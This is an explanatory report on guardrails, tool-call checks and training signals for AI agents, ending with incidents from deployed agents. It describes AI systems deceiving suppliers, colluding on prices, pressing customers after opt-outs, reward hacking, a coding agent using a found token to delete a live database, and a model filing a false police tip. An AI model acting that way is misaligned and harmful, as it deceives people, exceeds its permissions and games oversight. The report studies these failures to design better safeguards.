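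Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store, in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000 and a Claude-based manager called Luna. The store had made sales but no profit when Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* described how Luna managed its staff. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only gave warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own policy. Luna's main mistake was not recommending dismissal sooner.

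Andon Labs now also lets agents choose and start businesses with real money. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a same-day service for funeral programmes with two sales and a loss of $503, and a Christmas business with four sales and a loss of $177. Many new businesses lose money at first, so these figures are still weak evidence of how good the agents' decisions were.

### The same business run by many models

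Andon Labs compares models under equal conditions in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. The model searches for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weekday, season and weather. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated.

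Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after a deal. Others deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The guardrails accept an order to an overpriced supplier because the supplier exists, the account has enough money and no rule sets a maximum price. If the business paid $1.50 instead of $1 for each of 5,000 cans over the year, it would spend an extra $2,500, and the guardrails would not reject any of the calls.

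These are average final balances as of September 2026. The ones without a ± figure come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
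| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± $373 |

GPT-6 Astra made more than twice as much as GPT-5.6 Terra, even though Terra ranked tenth of the 63 models on the leaderboard. The balance doesn't show how much of a shortfall came from poor decisions and how much from malformed calls, but a model can usually just retry a rejected call. Andon Labs found that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating or finding better suppliers. Both habits concern which valid calls a model makes.

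Each average comes from only five or six runs. If the ± figure is the standard deviation, a typical run by Claude Opus 5 ended about $2,100 from its average. If it is the standard error of a five-run average, the typical distance is about $4,700. Either way, the $245 difference between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is too small to rank them, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra is large.

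The simulation also can't show which decisions were wrong. Measuring regret requires knowing the best available action on each day of the simulated year, which nobody has worked out. A higher balance for another model shows only that a better series of permitted actions existed.

A high balance isn't always a sign of good decisions either. The models are instructed that only their bank balance counts, and Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. An email with a false price history passes the same checks as an accurate one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier contest between machines on the same street, GPT-5.6 Sol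 proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. A real company would probably forbid some of this conduct, and its agents would then earn less than the leaderboard suggests.

### Stating a rule and acting on it

The simplest response to a poor decision is to add a rule to the agent's instructions, as Anthropic did with its research procedure. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) tested whether models that can apply a sales rule when asked about it also follow it during a sale. It used two tests for each rule, both with the same facts. One was a single question about a customer's request. The other was a conversation of up to six turns in which the agent tried to advance a sale. The agent had six tools for tasks such as sending material, quoting a price or registering a customer.

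In one pair, GPT-5 mini correctly distinguished a confirmed tuition price from unverified future fees. But after the customer asked it to stop selling, it offered again to verify the list of fees.

The table shows six of the eight models. A conversation counts as safe only if it reaches an acceptable end, such as a recorded opt-out, without a serious violation.

| Model | Correct on the question | Safe conversation | Serious violation in the conversation |
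|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 97.7% | 17.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.3% | 12.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.1% | 11.0% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 7.5% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 99.0% | 6.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 3.0% | 67.8% |

Qwen3-8B scored only 3.0%, partly because Qin and Zhao gave no credit when the agent's last message merely repeated the customer's words. Without that rule, it would have scored 21.4%.

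Unlike the poor prices in Anthropic's shop, these failures break rules, but tool checks miss most of them too. The software rejects a call that registers a customer who hasn't consented. In about 80% of the unsafe runs, however, the agent kept selling after the customer had set a limit. It did this in its messages, so there was no tool call to reject.

Qin and Zhao tried four additional procedures on Qwen3-8B, but these extra instructions gave no reliable improvement. The best raised the share of safe conversations from 3.0% to 8.6%, which could be due to chance, and telling the model to check its draft before sending lowered it to 1.0%. Replacing the sales goal with neutral assistance reduced serious violations from 67.8% to 53.6%, so the sales goal probably caused some of them.

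The gap of 80 to 93 percentage points between the two tests exaggerates how often models ignore rules they can apply, because a conversation also counted as a failure if the agent broke no rule but ran out of turns. A language model identified most of the violations, but Qin and Zhao report no comparison with human judgements. The results cover 19 basic situations in 48 wordings each, with scripted customers and one run per wording. In all 19, the rule forbade or restricted what the agent was under pressure to do, so the test can't measure how agents behave in ordinary sales. The models tested are small or well behind current ones.

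### Finished work that falls short

Current models have a similar problem with the quality of finished work. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standard they apply to each other's work. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

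A later test covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Code can confirm that an article is the right length and that its figures match the data. It would still accept an article that omits the main finding, because the finding isn't in a separate field that code can check. Epoch's graders could recognise the omission, but they applied one small employer's standard to a few tasks, and another employer might have accepted some of the same work.

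The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a similar result with older models. Agents produced spreadsheets, presentations and memos for 100 tasks that take a banker five hours on average. The bankers judged none of the results ready to send to a client and 27% of them unusable. They graded each task on about 150 criteria, but two human reviewers agreed on only 84.6% of their judgements. If experts disagree that often about finished work, a developer can't expect code to settle every case.

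### Turning a poor decision into a rule

Selling metal cubes below cost is a poor decision that a developer can turn into a policy breach. Let c be what the shop paid for an item, p its price, d any discount and m the minimum margin, meaning the share of the final price that the shop must keep as profit. The check accepts a sale only if

p − d ≥ c / (1 − m).

The chief executive's 50% margin means the customer must pay at least twice what the item cost. A cube that cost $80 must sell for at least $160, so code would reject a quote of $70 and any attempt to give the cube away. The check also requires a reliable figure for the item's cost, which became easier to supply once the inventory system displayed it. For a cube that the shop hasn't bought yet, the code would have to require a supplier's quote first.

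The same rule forbids some good sales. A drink bought for $2 might sell 40 cans a week at $3 and only 10 at $4. The weekly profit would be $40 at $3 and $20 at $4, but the check rejects the $3 price because its margin is 33%. Lowering m to zero would allow that price and still stop every sale at a loss.

Even that version blocks a sensible clearance sale. If a sandwich that cost $3 expires tonight, selling it for $2 is better than throwing it away. A developer can add an exception for food within a day of its expiry date, as long as the date comes from the delivery record. If the agent enters the date itself, a customer could persuade it to enter an earlier one.

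Refunds are another way around the rule. Suppose the shop buys an item for $10, sells it for $20 and later refunds $12 because the customer complained. The sale had a margin of 50%, but the shop loses $2. The check therefore has to run again on the price minus all refunds and credits. This is Kurady and colleagues' repair for threshold laundering. It would also block a full refund for a broken product, so refunds for faults need an exception, and somebody has to decide which complaints are genuine.

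The harness could apply a similar rule to purchases by requiring quotes from three suppliers before any order and rejecting an offer more than 10% above the cheapest. This would prevent many of the overpriced orders that lower a balance in *Vending-Bench 2*, but it could also block profitable ones. Suppose a machine that normally sells 20 cans a day at $3 is empty. The cheapest supplier charges $1 a can and delivers in seven days, while another charges $1.20 and delivers tomorrow. Buying 120 cans from the faster supplier would cover the six-day gap and earn 120 × $1.80 = $216, but the check would reject the order because the price is 20% above the cheapest quote.

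Fixed rules can still do better than an agent's own judgement. In CEO-Bench, a Princeton University test, agents started with $1 million and ran a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Most went broke, and a simple program that used fixed rules and no AI beat nearly all of them, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. Fixed rules may work better in a simulated market than in a real one, where customers can learn the rules and look for gaps.

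Catching the missed Irn-Bru sale would take a different mechanism, because Claudius made no tool call to check. A separate program could scan the customers' messages once a day, have a language model extract any offers, and alert a person when an offer is more than twice the lowest supplier price and the agent hasn't placed an order. This would have flagged the $100 offer, but in an office where people enjoy testing the agent, it would also flag many offers made as jokes.

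## Training experiments and what agents learn from checks

The guardrails described so far leave the agent's model unchanged. A model that tends to propose a certain forbidden refund will keep proposing it, and the guardrail has to reject it every time. Developers can also use a check's results to train the model to propose fewer forbidden calls, but the model then also learns from the check's mistakes and omissions.

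### How a verdict enters training

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task several times, a program scores each run, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Preference training uses pairs of runs instead of scores. The software adjusts the model to make the better run of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. A check can contribute to either kind of training in several ways:

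| Use of the check | What happens to a forbidden call | What the agent can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The harness doesn't run the call | Little, unless the block makes the run fail |
| Penalty | The run's score falls | To make the call less often |
| Error message | The agent reads the reason and tries again | To correct the call after a rejection, though not necessarily to avoid it |
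| Filter | The developers leave the run out of the training examples | Nothing from this run |
| Pairs | The run becomes the worse half of a pair | To prefer the permitted alternative |

A breach that the check doesn't detect has no effect on any of these. Suppose an airline's agent earns one point if all its calls are valid and two points if it completes the task. The scoring program doesn't test whether the agent got the customer's consent. A common method compares each run with the average for the same task:

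| Run | Score | Difference from average | Score with a 3-point penalty for missing consent | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the customer, then changes the flight | 3 | +1 | 3 | +2 |
| Changes the flight without asking | 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Leaves out the booking number and gives up | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Without the penalty, training makes the first two runs more likely by the same amount. If the score also rewarded short conversations, the agent would learn to skip the question. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, point out that the agent also stops learning under this method once every run succeeds, because all the scores are then equal. Even if half of those runs broke a rule, the agent would learn nothing about it.

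### Blocking forbidden actions during training

Researchers studied blocking agents' actions during training years before language-model agents became common, mostly in games and simulated control problems. They call the guardrail that does the blocking a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. A program finds every situation from which the agent can still obey the rule whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to a situation outside that group.

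One example is a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and once opened it must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If it replaces the choice, the developers have to decide how to score the rejected action. Giving it the replacement's score doesn't discourage the agent from proposing it again. A penalty does, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee a safe agent. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with either scoring method.

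In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a player loses by crashing. A shield estimated the risk of a collision over the next several steps and blocked moves that were too risky. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with it.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
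|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |
| Looser shield and the same penalty | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents did better during training, but after the shield was removed they won at least 94 fewer games than the agent that had trained without one. Penalties for blocked moves closed only part of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent had trouble learning what the danger was because the penalty came several moves before any crash.

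Removing the shield gradually can work much better. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents for 5,000 episodes on six grid puzzles, such as reaching an exit without meeting a robot. Some agents lost the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes. For others, the shield acted with a probability that fell slowly from one to zero, so the agents began to experience the results of their own unsafe choices while they still had some protection. These are the average numbers of safety violations per puzzle:

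| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Removed abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Here even removing the shield abruptly was better than never having one, which seems to contradict the Snake results. But the Snake agents went straight from shielded training to unshielded games, while Carr and colleagues' agents had thousands more episodes to learn. The puzzles also gave rewards so rarely that many unshielded agents never found a good strategy, while the shield helped agents reach the goal early on.

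These numbers are weak evidence of how a language-model agent would behave. The game agents started with no knowledge, whereas a language model can read the policy and may receive an error message that explains the rule. A shield also needs a formal model of the environment, which nobody has for a customer's side of a conversation. Pranger and Könighofer wrote in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that few researchers had applied shielding, and they demonstrated their new tool on small grid worlds. The reason for the dependence still applies to language-model agents, though, because an agent that never experiences a bad result or a penalty from an action gets no training signal to avoid it.

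### Training on a guardrail's verdicts

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained a language-model agent using a guardrail from NOMOS, the earlier system that compiles policy text into code. Yu tested the method on the banking (16 user tasks and 9 attacks), travel (20 and 7) and office work (40 and 14) sets of AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the text that tools return. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu wrote one page of rules for each set, including a rule against sending money to a recipient the user hadn't named.

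The training had these steps:

1. The agent, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, attempted each training task four times with the guardrail off.
2. The guardrail judged every call in the 2,351 recorded runs.
3. Yu trained the model on 158 runs that completed the task without a forbidden call.
4. Yu then built 113 pairs. The better run was a compliant success, and the worse one was a run on the same task, cut off just after its first forbidden call.

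Unlike the Snake agents, this agent carried out forbidden actions during the recorded runs. This was acceptable only because the bank was simulated.

Yu held back about 30% of the user tasks for testing. To find out whether the guardrail's verdicts caused the improvement, Yu also trained agents on pairs whose worse runs came from other sources. All results are for attacked tasks with the guardrail off:

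| Training | Worse runs that contained a violation | Test runs with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Compliant successes only | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Pairs with failures that broke no rule | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Pairs with any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Pairs with successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
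| Pairs with runs the guardrail rejected | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The trained agent committed fewer violations when more of the rejected runs in its training pairs contained one. When none of the rejected runs broke a rule, the violation rate stayed at 31.9%, so preference training alone didn't reduce it. That control used only 73 pairs, but training on 73 of the guardrail's pairs gave a rate of 6.2%, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the difference. The rate was 16.9% when the rejected runs were cut at a random point, compared with 9.2% for the matching agent, whose rejected runs were cut at the forbidden call. This suggests that cutting runs at the error also helps, though the difference could be due to chance.

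Some of the improvement carried over to new situations. Violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0% with attack wording that the agent had not seen in training. An agent that Yu trained only on banking and travel committed violations in 16.7% of office runs, down from 34.8%. Most of that reduction involved two tools that the office and travel tasks share. Forbidden file deletions, which are possible only in the office tasks, became more common.

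When Yu turned the guardrail back on, it intervened in 8.8% of the trained agent's runs, compared with 39.2% before training. With the guardrail on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, and the trained agent completed slightly more tasks, 36.0% versus 32.2%.

The experiment doesn't test whether a language-model agent comes to depend on a guardrail that is on during training. In a separate airline experiment, Yu trained an agent entirely on successful runs recorded behind guardrails, then tested it without guardrails. About 22 of its 47 changes broke a rule. But there was no matching agent trained on unguarded runs, so it isn't clear whether training behind guardrails contributed to these errors.

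### When agents learn to avoid a tool altogether

Yu's agent became safer partly by using some tools less or not at all. On travel tasks, its success rate fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. The only two travel test tasks that required a change needed a new calendar event, which the trained agent never created, so its success on them fell from 64.3% to zero. In banking, the number of payments the guardrail allowed fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, although some of the earlier payments were ones the attacker wanted.

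Yu tested this further in 41 situations from recorded runs. In each, the agent could use the same tool to make either a permitted or a forbidden call. The untrained agent made the forbidden call in 56.1% of situations and the trained agent in none. Training raised the rate of permitted calls only from 19.5% to 24.4%, so the trained agent made neither call in the other 75.6% of situations. It sent permitted payments and emails but never booked a hotel or created a calendar event.

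Yu concludes that agents learn the most from a guardrail's verdicts when two conditions hold. First, agents often succeed while breaking the rules; otherwise, training on success already teaches them to comply. Second, the examples show both permitted and forbidden uses of each guarded tool. If every payment in the examples is forbidden, the agent can't tell whether the problem is the recipient or the payment itself. Including permitted uses isn't always enough, since the recorded travel runs contained 25 legitimate calendar events.

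The guardrail's false blocks can make the problem worse. One rule accepted a calendar event only if the user's messages contained one of twelve words, such as "schedule" or "change". It rejected the event when a user wrote "add an event", because "add" wasn't on the list. That was a test task, but similar errors affected training. Of 71 successful training runs that the guardrail marked as violations, 26 contained only an action that the user had requested, so Yu never trained the agent on those correct actions. In ordinary use, a developer can fix a false block by changing the rule, but an agent that has learned to avoid the action may keep avoiding it.

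The airline tasks in τ²-bench did not meet Yu's first condition. Between 95% and 99% of the successful runs already followed the rules, because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state and so fails the task. Most of the worse runs contained the kinds of changes that the tasks require. Before preference training, the agent succeeded in 40.0% of runs. Afterwards, it made no changes and committed no violations in 60 conversations. It still succeeded in 31.7% of them, because an agent can pass many of these tasks by refusing.

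Training on filtered examples worked better there. The share of changes that broke a rule fell from 88.5% to between 33% and 47%, depending on the examples, and the success rate rose from 21.7% to as much as 40.0%. But those agents had trained on about half of the test tasks, so their success rates are probably too high.

### Breaches that the guardrail doesn't score

The drop from 37.2% to 10.3% in AgentDojo reflects only violations that the training guardrail can detect. Suppose that before training, 100 runs contain 37 violations that the guardrail detects and 10 that it misses. After training, it detects 10. The reported rate would be 10% whether the missed violations had fallen to zero or risen to 30.

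Yu lists several gaps of this kind. The guardrail allows payments to anyone already in the account's history, even if the attacker asked for them. Two rules, for creating calendar events and deleting emails, require only that the user asked for some change, so a user who asks to move a meeting could unintentionally authorise an attacker's deletion. A third rule checks the links in an email, but the policy restricts the recipient. An agent that learned to exploit these gaps would appear to comply.

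AgentDojo checks whether an attack succeeded without relying on the guardrail, and by that measure successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. This is good evidence that training made the agent safer against these attacks. But agents trained on successful attacks did just as well by this measure while committing twice as many violations by the guardrail's count, so this measure can't confirm the additional improvement from using the guardrail's verdicts in training. Yu and colleagues had also written the guardrail's rules with AgentDojo's attacks in mind. A stronger test would have people, or rules written by someone else, judge the same runs.

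### Penalties and doing nothing

An agent that only loses points has every reason to do nothing. Suppose it completes a task with probability s and earns one point for that, and breaks a rule with probability q and loses λ points. Attempting the task is worth

s − qλ

on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If s is 0.1 and q is 0.5, any penalty above 0.2 makes inaction the better choice. Without a reward for completion, inaction is the best choice at any penalty.

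In Li and Shi's experiments, agents that received only penalties completed no tasks in any repetition. Agents that received only a reward for the outcome solved simple administration and customer-service tasks, but in nearly every run they broke rules, such as the requirement to read a record before changing it. When Li and Shi combined the outcome reward with a penalty for each forbidden action, a credit for the compliant action and a few worked examples, violations almost disappeared and success stayed high.

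On TerminalBench, a set of harder command-line tasks, the penalty reduced destructive actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. Useful actions rose from about 4 to 13, so the agent hadn't become passive. But the small model completed only about 10% of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect the number of tasks a capable agent completes.

The same rules can be used to block tool calls and to train agents. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote rules about the order, number and content of tool calls. Half of each run's training score was the weighted share of these rules that it satisfied, and the other half depended on whether its answer was correct and how similar it was to a reference run. Training a small model on 300 examples raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 points on patterns of calls that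 it hadn't trained on. The tools only did arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so this is evidence that agents can learn the structure of a procedure, but not that they can learn a company's policy.

### Rewards for the form of a call

Most training for tool use includes a reward for well-formed calls. *ToolRL* (2025) gives a run 0 or 1 for its format and between −3 and 3 for how closely its calls match reference calls in tool name, argument names and values. A well-formed run with the lowest match scores −2 out of a possible 4, so the agent gains little from correct format alone. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) applies the same design to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Someone must know the right calls in advance, and if the reference calls leave out a required check, the agent learns to skip it too.

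Researchers disagree about whether to give partial credit for tool calls. *Tool-R0* (2026) awards 0.3 points for marking off text as a tool call, 0.3 if software can read that text and 0.4 if the text contains at least one usable call. The agent can therefore learn from partial successes before it can produce correct calls. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) gives one point only if both the format and the whole call are correct, and this scheme worked best in its experiments.

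In some tests, a surprisingly large part of the benefit comes from training agents to format their calls correctly. In one experiment, *MCP Bridge* (2025) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model only for producing readable calls, not for picking the right tool. The model scored 73.4% on a combined measure of choosing the right tools and avoiding wrong ones, the same as when it was trained with both rewards. Across all the models and measures, though, using both rewards worked best.

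Training can also destroy an agent's ability to write valid calls. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces such collapses to training that makes the tokens marking a call's structure too likely. Alternating reinforcement learning with training on correct examples made training more stable. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a lenient model grader contributed to repeated collapses by penalising invalid calls too little. The developers strengthened the checks, shortened the runs, and ended any run that contained a malformed call, giving it a score of zero. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps, but they made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the zero score contributed.

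### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In a simple form of it, an agent rewarded for valid tool calls can learn to make calls it doesn't need.

In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with Freebase, a large database of facts. The model had four tools for following links between entries, and an unsuccessful search returned an empty list with no explanation. They tried seven reward designs in turn. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped producing valid output for any of the 3,531 test questions.

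They then added rewards for valid calls, for following the right links and for reasoning that matched the calls. The agent learned to make exactly one call per question, always with the only tool that never returned an empty list. Every call would have passed a schema check. The agent answered 32.5% of the questions correctly, but only one correct answer contained anything the tool had returned. Removing its tools made no measurable difference to its success rate.

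Another design rewarded the share of calls that returned something the agent then included in its answer. At first, the share of questions the agent answered correctly from tool results rose, from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 training steps. Within the next 50 steps it fell to zero, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 39.5% to zero. The agent had switched to making one call and quoting the result, so 100% of its calls counted toward the reward. The same collapse occurred in all four repetitions.

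Agents that write software have also earned rewards by copying existing solutions. In an early training run for *Maco-RL*, agents recovered the finished code from leftover copies on the machine in 12.33% of all runs on one set of tasks, and in 42.84% of the runs that earned a reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also describes agents passing tests by looking up the original solution. Tests of the finished code can't detect this, so developers have to remove the copies or inspect how the agent got its result.

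Agents can also learn to exploit model reviewers. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which caused the language model judging them to approve wrong actions. Adding a check on the style of the calls stopped this. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for fixing and retrying could run the same test command several times. It therefore uses a coded check that subtracts a point for repeated or empty commands and never adds one, so the agent can't gain reward by satisfying the check. Li and Shi give credit for compliant actions, which carries more of this risk, so they insist that code, not a model, should verify those actions.

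Developers can look for such weaknesses before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes feeding faulty outputs to the scoring program to see which ones it accepts. For tool calls, these include wrong tool names, duplicate fields and wrong argument values. A scoring program that didn't check argument values would give full marks to a refund of $4,000 when the right amount was $40, and an agent trained on those scores could learn to keep making such errors.

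Another option is to train the guardrail instead of the agent. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to review tool calls, using permitted and forbidden calls from simulated services. In tests where a user tried to get the agent to break a rule, forbidden calls went through in 8.2% of cases, down from 19.6%. False blocks rose from 3.6% to 7.5% of legitimate cases. Shang and colleagues kept only examples that coded rules could settle, so the test doesn't measure how well the reviewer handles rules that code can't check.

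## Incidents and failure records from deployed agents

Most of the experiments so far used simulated companies, where a forbidden refund loses no real money. In 2026, agents connected to real systems deleted a company's database, sent the police a false tip about a murder and helped attackers take over thousands of Instagram accounts. Public reports of these incidents are detailed enough to work out which checks each action passed and why.

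### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, and its task involved only the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

The agent ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It searched the files on the machine and found a token, a long password that lets a program act for an account. PocketOS had created this token to manage its web addresses. The agent then sent Railway one request, which contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's own account of the incident is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails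 fix that*. It supports this breakdown:

| Check | Information it used | Why the call passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | The agent's understanding of its task | They forbade destructive actions, but no code enforced them |
| Schema check | The request | The operation and the ID had the right form |
| State check | The request and Railway's records | The volume existed |
| Access check | The token | The token was genuine and covered the whole account |
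| Policy check | None | The interface had no rule about deleting live data |

The volume's ID was a string of letters and digits that didn't show whether the volume held test or live data. A guardrail in Cursor could have searched the command for the word "delete" and asked a person to confirm. It would have needed Railway's records to find out that the volume was live. Railway had those records, but its API carried out any deletion that came with a valid token.

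Railway had a safeguard against this mistake, but only in its web dashboard. When a person deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the person could undo the deletion. The agent used the programming interface, which erased the volume immediately. Sankar and colleagues' proof for LeanGuard depends on every call with consequences passing through the guardrail, and the agent's call didn't pass through Railway's.

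Reports conflict on whether PocketOS lost its data, mainly because they describe different stages of the incident. The deletion also made the volume's backups disappear from the dashboard, so PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. Particle News describes missing reservations and customer sign-ups that weekend. Railway later restored the database from copies it keeps at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The data loss was therefore temporary, but it had already disrupted the rental businesses.

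Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups. It gives a person two days to notice a mistake and undo it, but Railway still accepts the same call and doesn't detect the error. The delay works well for a live database, since its users complain at once. If an agent deleted an archive that employees open once a month, the two days would probably pass before anyone noticed.

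### Agent error or missing access limits

Abdelwahab faults the agent for treating deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. According to Particle News' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules. That confession is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain a mistake can write a plausible one whatever the cause. The agent's actions are better evidence. It searched for a credential that nobody had given it for this task, then used it to delete something outside the staging environment.

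The other explanation is that the token's permissions were far too broad. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even one environment within it. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest token the easiest to choose. The deletion would have failed with a token limited to the staging environment.

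A narrower token might not have been enough, though. PocketOS needed this one to manage web addresses, probably including those of its live service. Abdelwahab describes these tokens as limiting where a program can act but not what it can do there, so a token for the live environment could still have deleted the live volume. Only a separate login method for outside apps offers finer permissions. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user asked Railway for keys with narrower powers.

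Both explanations are correct, but the access limits are the more dependable fix. A better model would attempt such deletions less often. A token with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion also protects against a person who runs a script with the wrong ID. The interface can't distinguish that person's call from an agent's.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer server for agents, which has a fixed set of tools. Whether that server is safe depends on which tools it offers and whether their effects can be undone. A fixed set of tools doesn't make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, despite the claim that it does. Agents in τ²-bench also have a fixed set of tools, and they regularly use them to break the airline's rules.

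### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

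Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. The model that made a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder had been told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, according to the report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A careful reader might count a false murder tip as destructive, but code can't test for that without a definition of the word.

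The form had little to check, because the name and contact fields were optional and the model left them blank. A state check wouldn't have helped either, because the police use the form to collect information that isn't in their records. A model reviewer with access to the page might have caught the error by noticing that there was no description for anyone to match.

The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached investigators. Officials haven't explained why, so it isn't clear whether a filter detected that the text was false or reacted to something else, such as the missing contact details. The spam label didn't alert anyone to what had happened. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police learned of it only when the company notified them on 7 October, according to the department's statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model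 submits false homicide tip*.

Anthropic found the tip while reviewing old transcripts. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the company began the review in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, then expanded it to tests on live websites.

A law professor writing in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* argues that the model treated any action not on a list of forbidden ones as acceptable. A developer can instead list the permitted actions, such as opening and reading pages, and block all others. The harness could then block every form submission outside a set of practice sites. This would have stopped the false tip, but it would also block harmless tasks such as searching a shop's catalogue, because a search box is also a form.

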